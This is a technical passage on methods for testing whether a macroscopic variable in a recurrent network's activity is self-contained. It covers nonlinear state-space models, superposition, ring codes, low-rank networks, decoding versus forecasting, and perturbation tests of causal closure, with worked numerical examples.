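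More data makes the difficulty worse. Liu and colleagues showed that translations learned from recordings approach this merged form as the number of samples grows and the interval between them shrinks. Earlier researchers recommended fitting a separate model within each attractor's *basin*, the region from which trajectories approach it, and this remains good advice for systems covered by the theorem. But the analyst then needs to know where the basins are, which is not trivial for a large network.

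### Nonlinear state-space models

One can also replace the matrices of a state-space model with neural networks. Beintema, Schoukens and Toth (2022), in *Deep Subspace Encoders for Nonlinear System Identification*, keep the innovations form but let a network $f$ update the latent state and a network $g$ read it out:

$$\hat z(t+1) = f(\hat z(t), u(t), \varepsilon(t)), \qquad X(t) = g(\hat z(t)) + \varepsilon(t)$$

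A third network, the encoder, computes the latent state from a window of past inputs and observations. It is the nonlinear counterpart of the fixed matrix that subspace identification applies to the stacked past. Training cuts the recording into short overlapping sections, starts each section's forecast from the encoder's estimate, and minimises the forecast error over the section. The computer can process the sections in parallel, and their short length makes the training loss smoother.

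Beintema and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the right model under certain conditions. One is that the inputs are independent of the noise, which fails for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Gradient descent can also end at a poor solution. For this search, the greatest drawback of a nonlinear model is probably that the analyst has to train a new forecaster for each candidate $Y = LX$. State-space models were attractive because, when the model is linear, one Riccati equation gives the self-prediction of any such $Y$.

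A different approach starts with the quantities of interest and learns whatever extra variables they need to form a closed system. In *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics Without Reconstructing Microscopic States*, Han, Zhao and Li (2026) studied an epidemic on a grid of 10,000 sites, among other systems. The fractions of susceptible, infected and recovered sites are not self-contained, because infection spreads between neighbours, so two grids with the same fractions can develop differently. Their model compresses the grid into 16 latent variables, learns a rule for how those variables change over time, and computes the fractions from them.

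Training such a model by penalising the difference between the predicted next latent state and the actual one can shrink the latent variables towards zero without learning their dynamics. If the encoder multiplies every latent variable by 0.1 and the readout multiplies by 10, all forecasts of the fractions stay the same, but the squared latent error falls to a hundredth of its previous value. $F$ avoids this problem because it does not depend on the scale of $Y$.

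Han and colleagues prevent the collapse by alternating. They first train the encoder to match next states computed by a frozen copy of itself, and then hold the encoder fixed while training the rule. The errors below, in standard deviations of the predicted quantity, are averages over three training runs:

| System | Ordinary joint training | Best other method | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|---|
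| Epidemic on a grid | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Two kinds of particles mixing | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Polymer stretching in a flow | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The improvement over the best alternative is large only for the polymer. A method that also had to reconstruct the microscopic state did fairly well on the mixing particles but poorly on the other two systems. Han and colleagues proved for a linear case that reconstruction favours high-variance directions even when they are irrelevant to the prediction, and the same objection applies to PCA. All three systems are physical simulations, so it is an open question how well the method works on a trained network's activity.

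### How to notice nonlinearity

An analyst does not need any of these models to find out whether a linear one is good enough.

**Compare linear and nonlinear forecasts.** The most direct check trains four forecasters of $Y$ and tests them on held-out episodes. Two use only the history of $Y$, and two add the full activity. In each pair, one is linear and the other is flexible, for example a small neural network. With enough data, the error variances in the opening examples would be:

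| Forecaster | Tanh unit | Product unit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, own history | 0.335 | 2 |
| Linear, full history | 0.25 | 2 |
| Flexible, own history | 0.25 | 2 |
| Flexible, full history | 0.25 | 1 |

The two flexible forecasters give the right answer in both cases, but the form of the flexible model matters. *Decoding the causal drivers of spatial cellular topology* defines nonlinear Granger causality with a function of the target's past plus a separate function of the other variable's past. Such a sum cannot represent $y(t+1) = y(t)\,x(t)$ plus noise, where $x$ gates the memory of $y$, so the flexible model for a GRU should be a single function of both histories. Too little data may also keep the flexible forecasts from improving on the linear ones.

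If a linear model's residuals are correlated from one step to the next, the model has missed something, often because its order is too low. Uncorrelated residuals are weaker evidence that it has missed nothing. The product unit's residuals are uncorrelated from one step to the next, yet their correlation with $x_1x_2$ at the previous step is 0.71. Correlating the residuals with products of past activations would reveal this. A network of 64 units has 2,016 pairs of distinct units, and about 100 would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the analyst should confirm any finding on new episodes.

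The same test is riskier when applied to activity the analyst has discarded. Di Antonio and colleagues kept enough principal components of brain scans to explain 99.5% of the variance and found the remainder indistinguishable from white noise. This is reasonable for removing measurement error, but it doesn't show that the remainder has no effect on the components they kept. In the earlier two-variable network, $x_2$ was also white noise, and it strongly affected $x_1$.

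Models should be tested on forecasts several steps ahead, because a model can predict the next step correctly for the wrong reasons. An example from Han and colleagues applies to the sum of a slow and a fast mode. The latent state holds the current sum and the next one, and the transition rule moves the second number into the first place and puts zero in the second. If both modes start at 1, the true sums are 2, 1.4 and 1.06, but the model gives 2, 1.4 and 0.

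Simulating the fitted model with its own noise can also reveal nonlinearity. With Gaussian noise, a linear model of the tanh unit produces values with a single peak centred on zero, while the real unit's values have two peaks, near −1 and 1. A histogram is enough to show the difference.

The analyst can divide the recording into regions by context, type of input or the location of the hidden state, and fit a linear model to each. The analyst should assign each time step to a region based on the present hidden state, never the next one, because selecting steps by their outcome biases the regression. If the eigenvalues differ between regions but the same weights $L$ give a low $F$ in all of them, the variable may still be self-contained and follow a nonlinear law. If the weights differ, as in the task with two input streams, a single linear variable cannot describe the whole recording.

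## Variables spread over many units

A self-contained variable can be spread over many units. Suppose 64 independent signals all have variance 1. One of them, $s$, keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, and the other 63 are white noise. An orthogonal matrix mixes the signals into 64 units, so that every unit receives every signal with a weight of 1/8 or −1/8. The signal $s$ accounts for 1/64 of each unit's variance, and a unit's latest value explains about 0.02% of the variance of its next one. Each unit looks like noise on its own, but the weighted sum that undoes the mixing recovers $s$ exactly, with $F = 0$ and a self-prediction of 81%.

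As noted earlier, an invertible linear mixing of the units leaves $F$ unchanged. If the recording is $X' = MX$ instead of $X$, the weights $LM^{-1}$ give the same $Y$. Barnett and Seth prove the more general result that no invertible transformation of the hidden state, linear or not, changes the transfer entropy. Milinkovic and colleagues accordingly warn against picturing a self-contained variable as a subnetwork, because every recorded unit may contribute to it. (A penalty on large coefficients, or equal noise added to every unit, can break the invariance in practice.)

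A linear search fails on some distributed codes. In a *curved* code, activity depends on a single number but curves through many linear dimensions. In *superposition*, the network represents more variables than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In a *context-dependent* code, the direction that carries a variable changes with the situation.

### Overlapping and shifting directions

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a layer with $n$ dimensions can linearly represent many more than $n$ features. The paper treats this, called superposition, as one type of distributed representation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates superposition with five directions in a plane. Some of them must overlap, since at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. A network can tolerate the overlap if few of the variables are active at once.

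For example, three variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ might share two units, with directions 120° apart and $a$ pointing along unit 1. Only one variable is active at a time, each equally often and with the same typical size. While active, $a$ keeps 0.9 of its value per step, and $b$ and $c$ keep 0.5. If unit 1's value is 1.0, either $a$ is 1 and unit 1's next value will be about 0.9, or $b$ or $c$ is −2 and its next value will be about 0.5. Unit 1 is not self-contained, because unit 2 is zero only in the first case and so helps predict unit 1's next value.

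Yet its $F$ is exactly zero, because $c$ cancels the correlation that $b$ creates between the two units at every lag. If we ignore the steps at which the active variable changes, a linear fit gives unit 1 a decay factor of 0.77, which is not the decay factor of any of the three variables.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes efforts to undo superposition with *dictionary learning*, which rewrites activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The result usually has more variables than the network has units, so it isn't a coarse description. But an analyst can take a single direction's strength in that combination, which is a nonlinear function of the hidden state, and test it with the flexible forecasters from the previous section.

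A similar averaging occurs when variables switch units between contexts. Suppose unit 1 holds $v$ and unit 2 holds $w$ in one context, and the two swap in another. If $v$ is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and $w$ by 0.5, a single fit to both contexts finds a factor of about 0.7 for each unit. Fitting each context separately recovers the factors 0.9 and 0.5.

Attention produces a milder version of this effect when it multiplies each neuron's response by a gain. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show that the number of linear dimensions then grows as the product of the dimensions needed for the responses and for the gains. If the responses to a stimulus need ten dimensions and the gains need three, the combination needs roughly thirty.

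### One angle on a ring of units

Features can also have a more complicated shape than a single direction, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. The standard example is an angle represented by many units whose preferred angles are evenly spaced around a circle. Each unit responds most at its preferred angle, and its response falls off as a Gaussian on either side. The angle alone determines all the activity, so the activity's *intrinsic dimension* is 1. Its *linear dimension* is the number of principal components needed to explain a large share of the variance, here 95%.

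De and Chaudhuri calculate this number from the waves that make up the bump of activity. The first two components are the cosine and sine of the angle $\varphi$, the next two are $\cos 2\varphi$ and $\sin 2\varphi$, and so on. If each unit's tuning has width $\sigma$ in radians, the variance of the $p$-th pair is proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2p^2}$. A narrow bump needs many fine waves. With the mean activity subtracted and enough units to cover the circle, the formula gives:

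| Tuning width (standard deviation) | Components for 95% of variance | Share in the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2 | 96% |
| 30° | 5 | 64% |
| 15° | 10 | 32% |
| 5° | 32 | 10% |

Halving the tuning width roughly doubles the number of linear dimensions, and recording more units does not reduce it. Variables with more intrinsic dimensions require far more linear dimensions. De and Chaudhuri find a linear dimension above 600,000 for broad Gaussian tuning to an eight-dimensional variable.

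*Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* reports the same trend in a recurrent network trained to track head direction. The paper sorted 77 of the network's units into seven groups of 11 by tuning width. The narrower a group's tuning, the higher the effective dimension of its activity.

If the angle on the ring takes a random step with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians at each time step, the expected value of $\cos p\varphi$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.045p^2}$ per step. This factor is 0.96 for the first pair, 0.84 for the second and 0.32 for the fifth. A linear state-space model of order 2 would keep the first pair. With 15° tuning, it would treat the other 68% of the variance as noise, even though the angle determines all of it. This matters little if only the angle is of interest, because its cosine and sine are enough to recover it.

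A model of order 10 explains far more of the activity but is more misleading. Each of the five pairs follows its own linear law with $F = 0$, and the pairs are uncorrelated with one another, so a search would list them as five separate self-contained variables. The values of $F$ are correct, but the count is wrong because all five pairs are functions of one angle.

If the ring has a preferred position, as in the pendulum-balancing agents described earlier, $F$ goes wrong too. Suppose the angle also moves by $-\beta\sin\varphi$ at each step, where $\beta$ is small. Before the random step, the next cosine is then approximately

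$$\cos\varphi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1 - \cos 2\varphi)$$

The second pair now improves a linear forecast of the first, although the first already determines the second. This is the same false alarm as with the tanh unit, but across a population of units.

### A solvable network with two coordinates

In the ring example, the law governing the angle was assumed. In *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent network that generates its own rotating angle and can be solved analytically. Matteo Carandini and Kenneth Harris led the work at University College London, with collaborators in Lausanne and Shanghai.

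Each of $N$ units gets a random position $\theta_i$ on a circle. Its total input $x_i$ changes in continuous time according to

$$\dot x_i = -x_i + \frac1N\sum_j J\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j - \Delta)\,\phi(x_j)$$

where $\phi$ is a step function: a unit is on when its input is at least zero and off otherwise. The shift $\Delta$ makes each unit excite most strongly the units a little further round the circle, which keeps the activity moving.

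The cosine of a difference splits into two products, $\cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, so the whole weight matrix has rank 2. Whatever the units do, they can only push the inputs along two patterns. Once any other initial activity has died out, two coordinates determine every input:

$$x_i = \kappa_1\cos\theta_i + \kappa_2\sin\theta_i$$

For infinitely many units, $J = \pi\sqrt2$ and $\Delta = \pi/4$, the law of these coordinates is very simple. In terms of their distance $\rho$ from the origin and their angle $\varphi$, it is

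$$\dot\rho = 1 - \rho, \qquad \dot\varphi = 1/\rho$$

The distance settles at 1 and the angle then turns at a constant speed forever.

The inputs trace a circle in two dimensions, but the outputs occupy more than two. At any moment the half of the units nearest to $\varphi$ are on and the others are off, so each unit's output is a square wave in time. A square wave contains only odd harmonics, whose variance falls as the inverse square of the harmonic number, so the eigenvalues of the outputs' correlation matrix come in equal pairs proportional to 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on. Two components explain 81% of the variance. Reaching 95% takes nine, 99% takes 41 and 99.9% takes about 400. No finite number explains all of it, although the network has no noise and isn't chaotic.

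"High-dimensional" here refers to a long tail of components that each hold little variance, while two components hold most of it. The measured dimensionality also depends on which quantity one records. In a plain recurrent network, the analyst can compute each unit's total input from the weights, and should look at that before concluding that the dynamics are high-dimensional.

### Comparison with the visual cortex

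The spectrum of the outputs does not reveal how many coordinates lie behind them. Schmutz and colleagues conjecture that for $d$ random coordinates on a sphere, passed through an activation function that raises positive inputs to the power $p$, the $n$-th eigenvalue falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ with

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{2p+1}{d-1}$$

The simulations agree with the formula. A step function ($p = 0$) of two coordinates gives an exponent of 2, but so does a rectified linear function ($p = 1$) of four coordinates.

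To estimate $d$ from recordings, they trained a network to predict one set of neurons from another through a narrow bottleneck, followed by a single layer with a power nonlinearity. They applied it to roughly 19,000 neurons per recording in the visual cortex of awake mice, fitting 1,000 target neurons at a time. The table gives the bottleneck width needed for 95% of the explainable variance, next to a purely linear version:

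| Condition | Nonlinear readout | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The grating results match the solvable network best. A few curved coordinates, which resemble the sine and cosine of the grating's direction, replace many flat ones. Without a stimulus, the two methods need almost the same width, so that result is little evidence for curvature. The lower linear number for natural images reflects the linear model's failure to explain as much of the variance there. Schmutz and colleagues caution that a narrower model for natural images may exist, since each session yielded only a few thousand training examples.

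*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, by contrast, finds no truly low-dimensional organisation in the visual responses it analyses, even those to gratings, and estimates about 150 dimensions for natural images. Whatever the dimensionality, the bottleneck model has no rule for the next time step, so it can show that a few coordinates summarise the activity but not whether those coordinates are self-contained.

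### Low-rank networks and latent states

The solvable network works because its weight matrix has low rank, and the linear case shows why this helps. Write the weights as $MN^{\mathsf T}$, where $M$ and $N$ each have $r$ columns:

$$X(t+1) = MN^{\mathsf T}X(t) + \varepsilon(t+1)$$

$N^{\mathsf T}$ computes $r$ weighted sums of the activity, and $M$ turns them back into activity patterns. Multiplying the equation by $N^{\mathsf T}$ shows that $Y = N^{\mathsf T}X$ is self-contained, with the law $G = N^{\mathsf T}M$. The two-variable network in which $x_2$ drives $x_1$ has rank 1. Its $N^{\mathsf T}$ computes $0.9\,x_1 + x_2$, the self-contained variable found earlier, and its $M$ sends the result only to $x_1$.

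*Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models* (Valente, Ostojic and Pillow, 2021) shows how to convert between such a network and a linear state-space model. Without noise, the activity is always a combination of the $r$ patterns in $M$, so $r$ latent dimensions suffice. Noise pushes the activity in other directions as well, and some of that noise feeds back through $N$ at the next step. The latent state then has to span the columns of both $M$ and $N$, which can take up to $2r$ dimensions. In the two-variable network, $x_2$ would be zero after one step without noise, but with noise it affects the next step, so this rank-1 network needs two latent dimensions.

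This doubling comes from the common assumption that the noise in the latent state is independent of the noise in the observations. The innovations form drops that assumption. If the latent state is what the network read at the previous step, then $A = N^{\mathsf T}M$, $C = M$ and $K = N^{\mathsf T}$, and $r$ dimensions are enough. To estimate $K$, an analyst should record noisy or varied activity, because a noiseless trajectory reveals the patterns in $M$ but can leave out part of what the network reads.

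Converting a state-space model into a low-rank network is exact only in special cases. The network's next activity depends only on its current activity, whereas the next observation from a state-space model generally depends on all earlier observations, because older values help average out measurement noise. The two models agree if the noise doesn't obscure the latent state, or in the limit of many units with random, independent readout weights. Valente and colleagues simulated one latent dimension with a decay factor of 0.97 and heavy measurement noise. With three units, the low-rank network got the correlations at longer lags wrong, but the discrepancy vanished as the number of units grew towards 100.

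Part of the argument still holds when the network is nonlinear. If $h(t+1) = \tanh(MN^{\mathsf T}h(t))$, then $N^{\mathsf T}h$ still determines its own next value, though the law is nonlinear. The macroscopic variable is a weighted sum of the units' activities even though the activity lies on a curved surface.

### Reading a variable and predicting it

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo et al., 2025) builds a general theory on this asymmetry between linear reading and nonlinear writing. In its networks, a unit's write weights determine how its activity varies with the variable, which neuroscientists call its tuning, and its read weights determine whether it affects the variable's future. A unit with write weights but no read weights is therefore tuned to the variable but does not affect the dynamics.

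Dinc and colleagues added 100 such units to a network that stored two bits, and disturbing them did not change the stored state. Networks trained only on a task contained few of these units, if any. In networks that stored three bits, the read, write and input weights of individual units had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Tuning can also change without disturbing the computation. When Dinc and colleagues changed the write weights in directions orthogonal to the read weights, networks with a few hundred units kept working despite large changes in tuning. Networks needed a few thousand units to withstand fully random changes, and changes along the read weights disrupted even networks of 300,000 units. An analyst comparing checkpoints of one agent can therefore expect the best decoder for a single group of units to change while the law governing the variable stays the same.

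They claim that a few thousand recorded neurons may be enough to decode a variable almost optimally, but that predicting its trajectory over seconds may take millions. The evidence for the claim about decoding is fairly direct. In recordings of about 3,600 neurons from mice deciding whether to lick, decoders of the trial type stopped improving at ten dimensions or fewer, and linear decoders did about as well as nonlinear ones.

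The evidence for prediction comes from simulation and a toy model. When each neuron forgets within about a millisecond, a thousand neurons could sustain a variable that lasts about as long, but one that lasts seconds took about a million. This is the number of neurons the network must *have*. For the number one must *record*, Dinc and colleagues analysed a simple bistable system, where the error in the estimated growth rate was proportional to

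$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{N_{\text{obs}}}}$$

as long as the $N_{\text{obs}}$ recorded neurons were a small part of the whole. Here $\tau$ is the variable's own timescale. Making the variable ten times slower requires a hundred times as many neurons for the same error.

Forecasting is harder than decoding because it repeats the estimated law at every step, while decoding only has to average out noise at one moment. For a slow variable, a small error in the decay factor greatly changes the forecast. A factor of 0.999 gives a half-life of 693 steps, and misestimating it as 0.998 cuts that to 346. The figure of a million depends on how the simulated networks were built, so it shouldn't be applied to trained networks, where a GRU's gates can hold a value for a long time and the analyst can record every unit. But an analyst who samples only 200 of 4,096 activations has the neuroscientist's problem of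 seeing only some of the units, and may decode a variable well but forecast it badly from the same sample.

### When the small directions matter

The same risk arises when an analyst records everything and then keeps only the largest principal components. How much the activity moves along a direction, measured by its variance, can differ greatly from how much the network uses that direction, measured by the read weights.

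In the two-variable network, a reduction that removes $x_2$ hides the dependence of $x_1$ on $x_2$. Principal component analysis does this if $x_2$ has variance 0.01 and a coupling of $b = 10$. The first component is then $x_1$, which accounts for 99.9% of the variance, but its true $F$ is still 0.69.

Dimensionality reduction can also make a self-contained variable depend on other units. Suppose a variable $s$ has variance 1 and keeps 0.9 of its value per step. Units 1 and 2 each hold $s$ plus private white noise of variance 0.5, and unit 3 holds 0.05 times the noise of unit 1. Subtracting 20 times unit 3 from unit 1 gives exactly $s$, which is self-contained and whose past explains 81% of its variance. Keeping two principal components preserves more than 99.9% of the total variance but almost entirely removes unit 3. The variable is then roughly unit 1, and unit 2 improves its forecast,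 with $F = 0.07$. The search would still find a self-contained variable in the reduced data, the average of units 1 and 2, but the past of this average explains only 56% of its variance.

Standardising the units does not help principal component analysis find a variable that is spread over many of them. In the network of 64 mixed signals, every unit already has the same variance. If $s$ had variance 0.1 instead of 1, it would be the last principal component, even though it would be the only predictable one. Canonical variate analysis ranks directions by predictability, so it would put $s$ first, given enough data to fit all 64 units.

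### What a good linear decoder establishes

Every macroscopic variable of the form $Y = LX$ can be decoded perfectly by the linear map $L$. This includes the plain average, a single unit and any random weighted sum. The future values of nearly all these variables depend on the rest of the activity, so a high decoding score does not show that a variable is self-contained.

Curved codes make the score even less informative. Schmutz and colleagues note that a readout from their network can represent arbitrary periodic functions of the angle. Dinc and colleagues prove that, in their class of networks, linear readouts can approximate any differentiable function of the underlying variables, given at most one extra dimension. For example, on a ring with narrow tuning, a linear decoder can measure how close the angle is to north. When its output is near zero, the angle may be just out of range or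 on the far side of the circle, and the forecast differs between the two. The decoder therefore recovers a real quantity whose current value doesn't determine its future, even though the angle's does.

If a decoder works well, the variable is linearly readable in the recorded situations, and a later layer could use it. But the variable may not follow the right law, as happened in the tutoring network trained on shuffled histories. To test whether a decoded variable evolves by itself, a researcher can use the decoder's weights as $L$ in the held-out comparison of forecasts described earlier.

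## From prediction to intervention

A Granger test uses only the hidden states that the network reached on its own during recording. If the discarded detail never varied separately from the macroscopic variable in those runs, the test cannot show what would happen if it did. A variable can therefore look self-contained on every recorded trajectory and still depend on the rest of the network. With an artificial network, the analyst can check for this dependence by changing the hidden state and running the network from there.

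### A sum that passes by accident

Take the two-unit network from earlier, now without noise:

$$h(t+1) = W h(t), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of the network's two activations does not determine its own next value, which is $x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$. But activity along the direction (1, −2) is multiplied by 0.6 at each step, while activity along (1, 1) is multiplied by 0.9. After 20 steps the two activations are practically equal, and the sum is then multiplied by about 0.9 at each step. In a recording that starts there, the sum's past values predict its next value almost perfectly.

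Pushing the hidden state by (1, −1) leaves the current sum unchanged but makes the next sum 0.2 higher than it would have been. The gap grows to 0.30, 0.34 and 0.35 over the following three steps before it starts to close. A push of (1, −2) also leaves the current value of $2x_1 + x_2$ unchanged, but it doesn't affect any later value of that variable.

Fitting a matrix to the late recording would not reveal the difference. A regression that favors small coefficients sets all four entries to 0.45, which reproduces the recording exactly. In that fitted network, the sum really is self-contained.

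This happens only when the detail hardly moves by itself, and noise can keep it moving. When both units receive independent noise of equal size, the sum has $F = 0.015$, which is detectable in a long enough recording. In a linear network with noise in every direction, a true $F$ of zero guarantees that a push in the discarded directions has no effect. But $F$ also depends on the amount of noise. If the noise in the difference between the units has a tenth of the standard deviation, and the noise in the sum stays the same, $F$ falls to about 0.00016, although the push still shifts the next sum by 0.2. $F$ measures how much the detail contributed to the recorded activity, which can be very little even when the connection is strong.

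In a nonlinear network, recordings can fail to reveal a connection even if noise perturbs the activity in every direction. Suppose a second unit affects $Y$ only when its activation exceeds 3, but its activation never exceeds 2 in the recordings. Then no forecaster, however flexible, could learn about the connection from those recordings.

### Pushing in the ignored directions

For a macroscopic variable $Y = LX$, a perturbation test can go as follows:

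1. Pick a step from a recorded episode and save the hidden state $h$, all later inputs and any random numbers that the network will use.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ and remove the part that $Y$ registers, which leaves $\delta = (I - L^{+}L)\,v$, where $L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Then $L\delta = 0$.
3. Run the network from $h$ and from $h + \delta$ with the same inputs.
4. At each later step, compute the squared difference between the two values of $Y$, and average it over many pushes and starting points.

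Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from canceling. In the earlier example where a unit receives the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$, flipping $x_1$ raises the unit's next value by 2 half the time and lowers it by 2 otherwise. The average change is zero, as is the linear $F$, but the average squared change is 4.

The two runs also need the same inputs and random numbers, since otherwise they would diverge for reasons unrelated to the push. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* gave its normal, silenced and boosted networks the same starting state and noise. As a control, it also silenced neurons outside the populations that collect the noise, and the network still switched between clusters. For $Y$, a suitable control is a set of random weighted sums of the same scale, each tested with pushes that do not immediately change its value. If these sums depart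 as little as $Y$ does, the result is not very informative about $Y$.

For an agent, both copies should receive the recorded observations. In the live task, a push could change an action, and $Y$ might diverge only because that action changes the agent's later observations.

The sum's departure peaks after a delay, so the analyst should follow $Y$ for several steps and not look only at the end. Li and colleagues found that their trained agents returned to the same loop after either the hidden state or the environment was disturbed. In such a network, every departure eventually disappears, whether or not $Y$ is self-contained.

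Random pushes can also miss a dependence on only a few discarded directions. If a variable of scale 1 in a network of 256 units depends on just one of the 255 discarded directions, a random push of length 1 typically moves the state only about 0.06 along that direction. For small pushes, the analyst can instead compute the most sensitive direction from the network's Jacobians $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ along the recorded run. The effect of a push $\delta$ after $k$ steps is $L J_k \cdots J_1\,\delta$. The largest singular value of $L J_k \cdots J_1$, restricted to the discarded directions, is the largest effect per unit length of push.

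### How large the push should be

Small pushes measure the local response but can miss a memory. The earlier unit with the rule $\tanh(3y)$ rests at 0.995. If we push it down by 0.5, it returns to within 0.01 of that value in two steps. If we push it down by 1.2, it moves to the other resting point and stays there. If $Y$ later depends on which resting point the unit is at, only the larger push reveals this.

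Large pushes can take a GRU's activations outside the range from −1 to 1, or saturate units so that a real connection has no effect. A reasonable scale is the natural spread of the discarded detail when $Y$ is held fixed. The analyst can estimate this spread by regressing the discarded directions on $Y$ and computing the covariance of the residuals, then draw pushes with that covariance. Repeating the test at half and twice that size is also worthwhile, because the departure should halve and double too if the response is linear over that range.

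Some experiments instead set all the activity in a subspace to zero. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) does this at every step, rebuilds the hidden state from the remaining subspaces and measures accuracy on 500 held-out trials per task. This is a good way to test whether a task needs a subspace, but it is harder to interpret as a test of self-containment because the size of the perturbation depends on how far the activity was from zero.

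### Swapping in states from other runs

The analyst can avoid inventing hidden states by taking them from other runs. If two runs have the same value of $Y$ at some step, the analyst can replace the first run's hidden state at that step with the second's and continue with the first run's inputs. Exact matches are rare when $Y$ is continuous, so the analyst uses a close match and corrects the small remaining difference in $Y$.

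Suppose activity moves around a ring by 10° per step, and $Y$ is the cosine of the angle. $Y$ is zero at both 90° and −90°, but one step later it is −0.17 if the activity started at 90° and 0.17 if it started at −90°. Swapping one state for the other keeps the current value of $Y$ but changes the next one, so the cosine alone is not self-contained.

Swapping does not reveal the problem with the sum in the noiseless two-unit network. Once the activations are equal, any two hidden states with the same sum are identical, so there is nothing to swap. A swap tests only whether differences that occur in the network's normal activity affect $Y$, while a push can also test differences that never occur in that activity.

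### Causal closure and its conditions

Causal closure, as Rosas and colleagues define it, is equivalent to informational closure. But it supports claims about interventions only if $X$ is the whole system or the interventions leave the conditional probabilities of $X$ unchanged. A network with frozen weights and fully recorded activity and inputs is an unusually favourable case for such claims, because editing its hidden state does not change its update rule.

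Their model of a gas illustrates the ideal case. Forty molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If 30 are on the left, the left count falls with probability $0.75q$, regardless of which 30 they are. Swapping equal numbers of molecules between the chambers is a push that leaves the count unchanged, so it doesn't change the probabilities of later counts.

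Yet a variable can be informationally closed and still fail to predict its own next value after an intervention. In the earlier cycle $a \to b \to c \to d \to a$, the variable has the value A in the first two states and B in the others, and its last two values determine the next. If we move the system from $a$ to $b$, the present value is still A, but the next value is B instead of A. The last two values now give the wrong prediction because the intervention put the system in a state inconsistent with them.

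For predictions to hold after every push, the present value of $Y$ must be enough to predict its future. The corresponding property in the paper is *strong lumpability*: $Y$ is Markov, with the same transition probabilities, whatever distribution the microscopic states start from. Informational closure implies this if $Y$ is Markov and $X$ is a stationary Markov chain in which every state can eventually lead to every other, with no fixed period. The proof covers discrete states, but the conditions explain the two-unit example. Without noise, unequal activations never return once they have died out, so a late recording contains no information about them.

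If predicting $Y$ requires its past values, the analyst can still test it fairly by matching the last few values of $Y$ when swapping, instead of only the present one. In the cycle, matching two values leaves only one possible state, so $Y$ passes the test.

### When a fitted transition matrix is causal

One variable can also help to predict another without influencing it. The tutorial *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* illustrates this with a simplified cardiovascular system in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, but neither of these influences the other. If a researcher measures only heart rate and blood pressure, one may help to predict the other because both reflect earlier breathing. Changing the heart rate, however, would not change the blood pressure. The two units that recorded the same moving object, each with its own noise, have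 the same structure. $F$ between them was 0.07, but pushing one has no effect on the other.

A hidden variable in the middle of a chain causes a different error, in which the influence is real but the direct link is false. The tutorial simulates a chain of five variables, each driving the next, and hides the third. With 50,000 steps, a Granger test finds the two direct links that remain visible, plus three false ones. More data makes the false link from the second variable to the fourth look more certain, with its test statistic rising from 19.1 at 2,000 steps to 799.8 at 50,000. A state-space method recovers the full chain, including the hidden variable, but the user must specify that there are five latent dimensions and which of them are measured. The method cannot recover the chain with only four latent dimensions.

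To read a transition matrix causally, one treats each row as a separate mechanism. An intervention holds one component at a chosen value while all the others keep following their own equations. The tutorial lists three requirements:

- **Matching time steps.** If the system runs in continuous time, a matrix fitted to samples can contain links that are really indirect paths. A recurrent network recorded at every step avoids this, but keeping only every tenth step brings the problem back.
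- **Independent noise.** If the noise in different components is correlated, they are linked within a single step, and the transition matrix does not show those links. A network's input usually reaches many units at once, so this requirement often fails unless the model includes the inputs.
- **A complete latent state.** It must contain every process that matters, so choosing the number of latent dimensions is already a causal assumption.

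The data may not determine the matrix because, as discussed earlier, changing the latent coordinates changes which entries are zero but leaves every forecast the same. A penalty that favours zeros selects one version of the matrix without showing that it is the right one. Knowing how the latent state maps to the recorded activity can fix the coordinates if there are at least as many independent measurements as latent dimensions.

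With an artificial network, we can also test the model's causal predictions. If the innovations are the only noise and they enter through the update, a push $\delta$ acts like an innovation, so the fitted model predicts that $Y$ will have moved by $LCA^kK\delta$ after $k+1$ steps. In the example of the two recording units, a model fitted without the object would predict that pushing one unit changes the other. In the real network, the other unit would not change, which would reveal the missing driver.

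### Are perturbed states too unnatural?

The push by (1, −1) creates a state that the noiseless network would never reach from its late activity. A critic could therefore say that the push shows nothing about how the network normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", which are units, directions or circuits that are inactive in normal operation but influence behaviour after an intervention. The fast mode of the two-unit network is such a pathway once it has died out. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that an intervention can even produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions work through the network's normal mechanism.

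A large distance from normally visited states is a warning sign but not decisive, because a push of any size along (1, −2) leaves $2x_1 + x_2$ unchanged in the two-unit network. It is still better to stay within normally visited states where possible. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface they normally occupy instead of in a straight line. On a ring, the straight path between opposite angles passes through the centre, which corresponds to no angle.

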